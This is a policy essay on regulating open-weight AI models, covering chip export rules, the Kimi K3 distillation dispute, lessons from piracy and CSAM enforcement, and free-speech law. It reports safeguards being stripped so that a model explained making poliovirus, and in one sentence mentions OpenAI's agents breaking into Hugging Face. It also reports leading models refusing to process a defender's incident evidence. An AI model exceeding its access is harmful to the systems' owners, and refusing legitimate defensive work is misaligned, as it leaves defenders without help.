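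Chips are a better target for control than published weights. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls control of computing power the only realistically enforceable option, because chips are scarce and traceable while software costs almost nothing to copy. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

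Early signs suggest that this will delay new models. Moonshot's major releases have come about six months apart, and the company expects a gap of a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) may have to postpone its next flagship into 2027. But on 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion weights and, by the company's account, performs as well as models three or four times its size. The rule has no effect on the copies of K3 that people already have.

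The developer can do the most before release. It can, for example, remove dangerous material, such as papers on making viruses more contagious, from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found that this filtering resisted malicious retraining more than ten times as well as defences added after training. Other attempts to make models resist tampering have failed badly, and a few minutes of retraining on a few dozen examples can undo them. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model that has learned to write good software has already learned much of what it needs to attack software.

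Safety reviews of open-weight models would be better if they judged what a model can do after testers have removed its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because users can remove them too. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and the model answered. Some people think reviewing open-weight models is pointless for this reason. MacCarthy replies that users can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by retraining them. This reply is weak, since the developer of a closed model can refuse to retrain it or can cut off the customer.

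A rule about release binds only developers within a government's reach. MacCarthy would therefore make access to the American market conditional on passing the same safety review. This gives the United States some leverage, because Chinese developers want foreign users. Lawfare quotes Z.AI's director of product, who said the company had to be open "for people to use our models". *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) likewise proposes testing Chinese models as the government would test any others.

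### What blocking did to film piracy

British courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy websites since 2011. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking, using records of the websites that a panel of British internet users visited. In each round, they compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, before and after the block. If the frequent users' behaviour changed more, the block was the likely cause.

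In 2012 internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the best-known piracy site. Its users moved to other piracy sites or disguised their location, and their use of legal services did not increase. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 worked better. When providers blocked 53 sites in November 2014, visits to them fell by about 90 per cent, and total piracy by the people affected fell by about 22 per cent. Their use of paid services such as Netflix rose by 7 to 12 per cent.

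The comparison is fairly convincing, though people who let researchers track their browsing may be more law-abiding than most pirates, and the film industry helped to fund the researchers' centre. It suggests that ordering only Hugging Face to remove a model would work about as well as blocking The Pirate Bay did, and that many users would give up only if several large hosts removed the model together.

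France tried to deter users instead. Under a 2009 law known as Hadopi, people whose connections were used for piracy received two warnings and could then lose internet access for up to a year. Danaher and colleagues compared iTunes sales in France with sales in five other European countries. As the French became aware of the law, song sales rose 22.5 per cent and album sales 25 per cent more than in the other countries. The rise was largest for heavily pirated genres such as rap, which makes it more likely that the law caused it.

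Most of the increase came before the agency had sent any warnings, so publicity seems to have caused much of it. Courts ordered the harshest penalty, suspension, only once, for fifteen days, before the government abolished it in July 2013. Other economists surveyed 2,000 French internet users and found no sign that the law deterred piracy, and some evidence that people switched to methods the agency did not monitor. The results conflict, but even the favourable study is about ordinary music fans who had an easy legal alternative.

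That suggests a ban on using a particular model at work could work. If a similar legal model costs only a little more, a small risk of a fine may be enough to persuade a company to switch.

### How far abuse images still circulate

Governments have tried much harder to suppress CSAM than piracy, with prison sentences for possession and close cooperation between police forces. These efforts greatly reduced hosting in Britain. The Internet Watch Foundation traced 18 per cent of known abuse imagery to British servers in 1996, and less than 1 per cent every year since 2003.

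The images mostly moved abroad. In 2024 the foundation confirmed 291,273 reports of abuse imagery, more than in any earlier year, and traced most of it to servers in the European Union. The American clearing house received 20.5 million reports that year, containing about 63 million files. These totals include duplicates and rise when companies search harder, so they don't measure how much CSAM exists. But they do show that decades of severe law have not made it scarce for people who look for it.

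Governments can still punish some of the people who use a model whose weights are public. In March 2025 police shut down Kidflix, a streaming site for child sexual abuse videos that about 1.8 million users had visited in three years. Investigators had identified 1,393 suspects when Europol announced the operation, or about one for every 1,300 users.

The ban on CSAM is worth having even at that rate, because each arrest can protect a child and each deleted copy spares a victim some harm. The same reasons justify banning models that imitate abused children, and they justify the new British offence covering tools for making such images. But the comparison gives little reason to think a ban could keep a dangerous model away from every terrorist, because if 1.8 million people could find one criminal website, a few dozen could find a banned file.

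### When one copy is enough

A record label's loss depends on how many people pirate its songs. If a block cuts the number of pirates from a hundred to ten, the label's loss falls by 90%, even though the songs are still available somewhere. When a model can be used as a weapon, the harm depends on whether anyone succeeds in using it that way, and one surviving copy of the weights can supply every attacker.

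Suppose 90 dabblers and ten organised groups want to use a model for a catastrophic attack each year. Each dabbler has a 0.01 per cent chance of success, and each group has a 5 per cent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40.7 per cent. A ban that stopped all the dabblers and none of the groups would lower it to 40.1 per cent. The ban would stop 90 per cent of the would-be attackers, but *e*, the share of the harm that a restriction prevents in the previous section's decision rule, would be less than 2 per cent.

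If the hundred attackers were instead all alike, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding, the total risk would be 39.4 per cent, and stopping ninety of them would reduce it to 4.9 per cent. Even a leaky ban could then be very valuable. The disagreement between Peng and MacCarthy therefore depends on whether the people who would give up looking for a banned model are also the people likely to do serious damage with it.

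Banning a model probably wouldn't stop the professional gangs that do much of the damage from hacking, because finding a banned file is much easier than breaking into a bank. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

For biological weapons the answer is less clear, because a model might make a beginner dangerous. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and motivation when it tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993 but used the wrong strain of the bacterium. A group like that might have succeeded with expert advice. It could also easily have obtained a banned model, since downloading a file is far easier than growing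 anthrax. A ban might still stop people who act on impulse.

Governments can also guard against harm without acting on the model. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that companies refuse to make the genes of a dangerous virus for customers who have no good reason to want them. This screening works just as well whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Better security at banks also works regardless of where an attacker got help.

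### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 the US government came close to testing some of these measures. On 16 July Moonshot released K3, which did nearly as well as the best American models on several benchmarks. CEPA's *AI Confusion* puts K3's price at half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Startups in the United States and Europe were already moving to Chinese models, and shares in American AI companies fell.

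Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to train K3. He alleged a covert, industrial-scale operation and said Moonshot also used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, called the alleged conduct "IP theft and industrial espionage". A Moonshot executive had denied distillation the day before and credited the company's own design. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

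Several researchers doubted that Moonshot had enough time to distil Fable on that scale. The June export order had limited public access to Fable to less than three weeks in total before K3 came out. This weakens the accusation about Fable, but Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models. The House committees later cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

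Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". Americans need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on that list, which the Commerce Department maintains. According to Lawfare, officials also considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

These measures would have had different effects. As ComplexDiscovery explains, sanctions could stop Americans from dealing with Moonshot, while a place on the Entity List mainly limits what Americans may send to it. Neither would delete a copy of K3. The milder measure has already been tried on Z.AI, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in January 2025. Twenty months later, Z.AI published a model that American government scientists considered the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking. Only liability for hosting would have directly limited downloads,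 and only from American sites.

Nearly 200 startups asked President Trump not to cut off Chinese models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in which 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, warned against "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google soon signed too, and the letter eventually had more than 230 signatories. They argued that open weights increase competition and give defenders the tools that attackers already have. Many also had money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that people use to run open-weight models.

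When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack because leading American models refused to process the evidence. Their safeguards could not distinguish the defender from the attacker. A ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face worse off.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE reports that he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, except those from smaller developers. All three measures apply before publication, when the law works best. They would also help Anthropic, because the first two would slow its Chinese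 competitors and a large company can absorb the cost of the third.

### Where matters stood in December

The US government did less than it had threatened. Its August review exempted open-weight models, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation.

In October Anthropic described new defences that banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. It admitted that this cost it sales and might disrupt some legitimate customers. The Business Times reports that such defences were part of the reason for Z.AI's delay, so they seem to have worked at least partly.

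A bill introduced in Congress on 1 October would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from China and certain other countries, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's draft defence budget would similarly restrict the Pentagon, and would cover models retrained or distilled from the forbidden ones. The House committees recommended on 20 November that the government keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure. By early December none of these proposals appeared to be law, and an ordinary American business could still download K3.

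### A commercial grievance treated as a threat

Distillation is closer to piracy than to an attack. The developer loses sales to a competitor that spent less on research, a loss that money can compensate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers claims for copyright, unfair competition and trade secrets, but concludes that breach of contract is usually the strongest claim because the distiller broke the developer's terms of service. But those terms don't bind someone else who later downloads the distilled model. The firm also observes that AI companies accused of training on pirated books are in an awkward position to complain.

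By the standards of the copyright cases, closing accounts, improving defences and suing for damages would be a proportionate response to distillation. Financial sanctions, which governments also use against arms dealers and terrorists, would be disproportionate. Anthropic's technical defences did the most to limit distillation, and the sanctions were threatened but not imposed.

There is also a security argument, which grew stronger during the autumn. In September an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public only five months earlier. The House committees estimate that removing the model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. If that is right, officials have a serious reason to restrict such models, and distillation matters to security because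 it shortens the time before a dangerous ability becomes public.

A model's danger depends on what it can do, not on who trained it or how. A Chinese model distilled from Claude that can only write advertisements poses no threat to power stations. An American open-weight model that its developer trained honestly could pose a serious one, yet the federal review would exempt it. By threatening companies over distillation while exempting open-weight models from testing, the administration treated a commercial grievance more harshly than a security threat. Amodei's third proposal and MacCarthy's testing rule both avoid this mistake.

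The chip rule is harder to classify because it slows dangerous and harmless models alike and burdens countries that have distilled nothing. According to Morrison Foerster, it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The government says companies there may pass the chips on to China. The rule is a plausible response to smuggling, but it is heavy if the harm being addressed is a breach of Anthropic's terms of service.

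### Is a model file speech?

An American ban on publishing or hosting weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The most relevant cases concern encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders can't read them. In the early 1990s the US government regulated the export of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. When somebody posted the encryption program PGP on the internet in 1991, it spread abroad almost immediately. Officials investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him.

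Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v Department of Justice* (1999) a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it let officials refuse permission to publish without clear limits, firm deadlines or adequate court review.

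*Bernstein* is weaker support for publishing weights than people often suppose, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no final ruling followed. The majority also stressed that it was not treating all software as expression. A judge could easily agree with Rozenshtein that weights are mainly instructions for a machine. But if a court treated them as speech, a secret licensing system with no published threshold would have the same faults as the one Bernstein challenged.

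A later case is more favorable to the government. In *Universal City Studios v Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, even though many other sites had copies. The court reasoned that the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed, and so needed a less compelling justification. A court could uphold a ban on hosting dangerous weights for the same reason.

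Chinese developers have little protection of their own, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations acting abroad have no First Amendment rights, though American hosts and users do. In January 2025 the court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, mainly because the app could collect Americans' data for China. That reasoning does not apply well to a model that runs on the user's computer and sends no data to its developer.

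The emergency powers law that presidents usually use to impose sanctions doesn't let them restrict imports of "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's attempts to ban TikTok partly for this reason. Moonshot's American users could argue that downloadable weights are also informational materials, a question no court has decided.

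The case that most favours suppressing dangerous knowledge is *United States v Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication because he feared that a mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

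Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, not that it would let a reader build one at home. A model that could coach a beginner through making a contagious pathogen would give the government a stronger case for an injunction. But the government would need good evidence that the coaching worked, and probably a new statute, since Congress has not given it a power over weights like the one in the Atomic Energy Act.

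No higher court reviewed Warren's order. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a small newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. An injunction against the developer of a dangerous model would become pointless just as quickly once someone else posted the weights.
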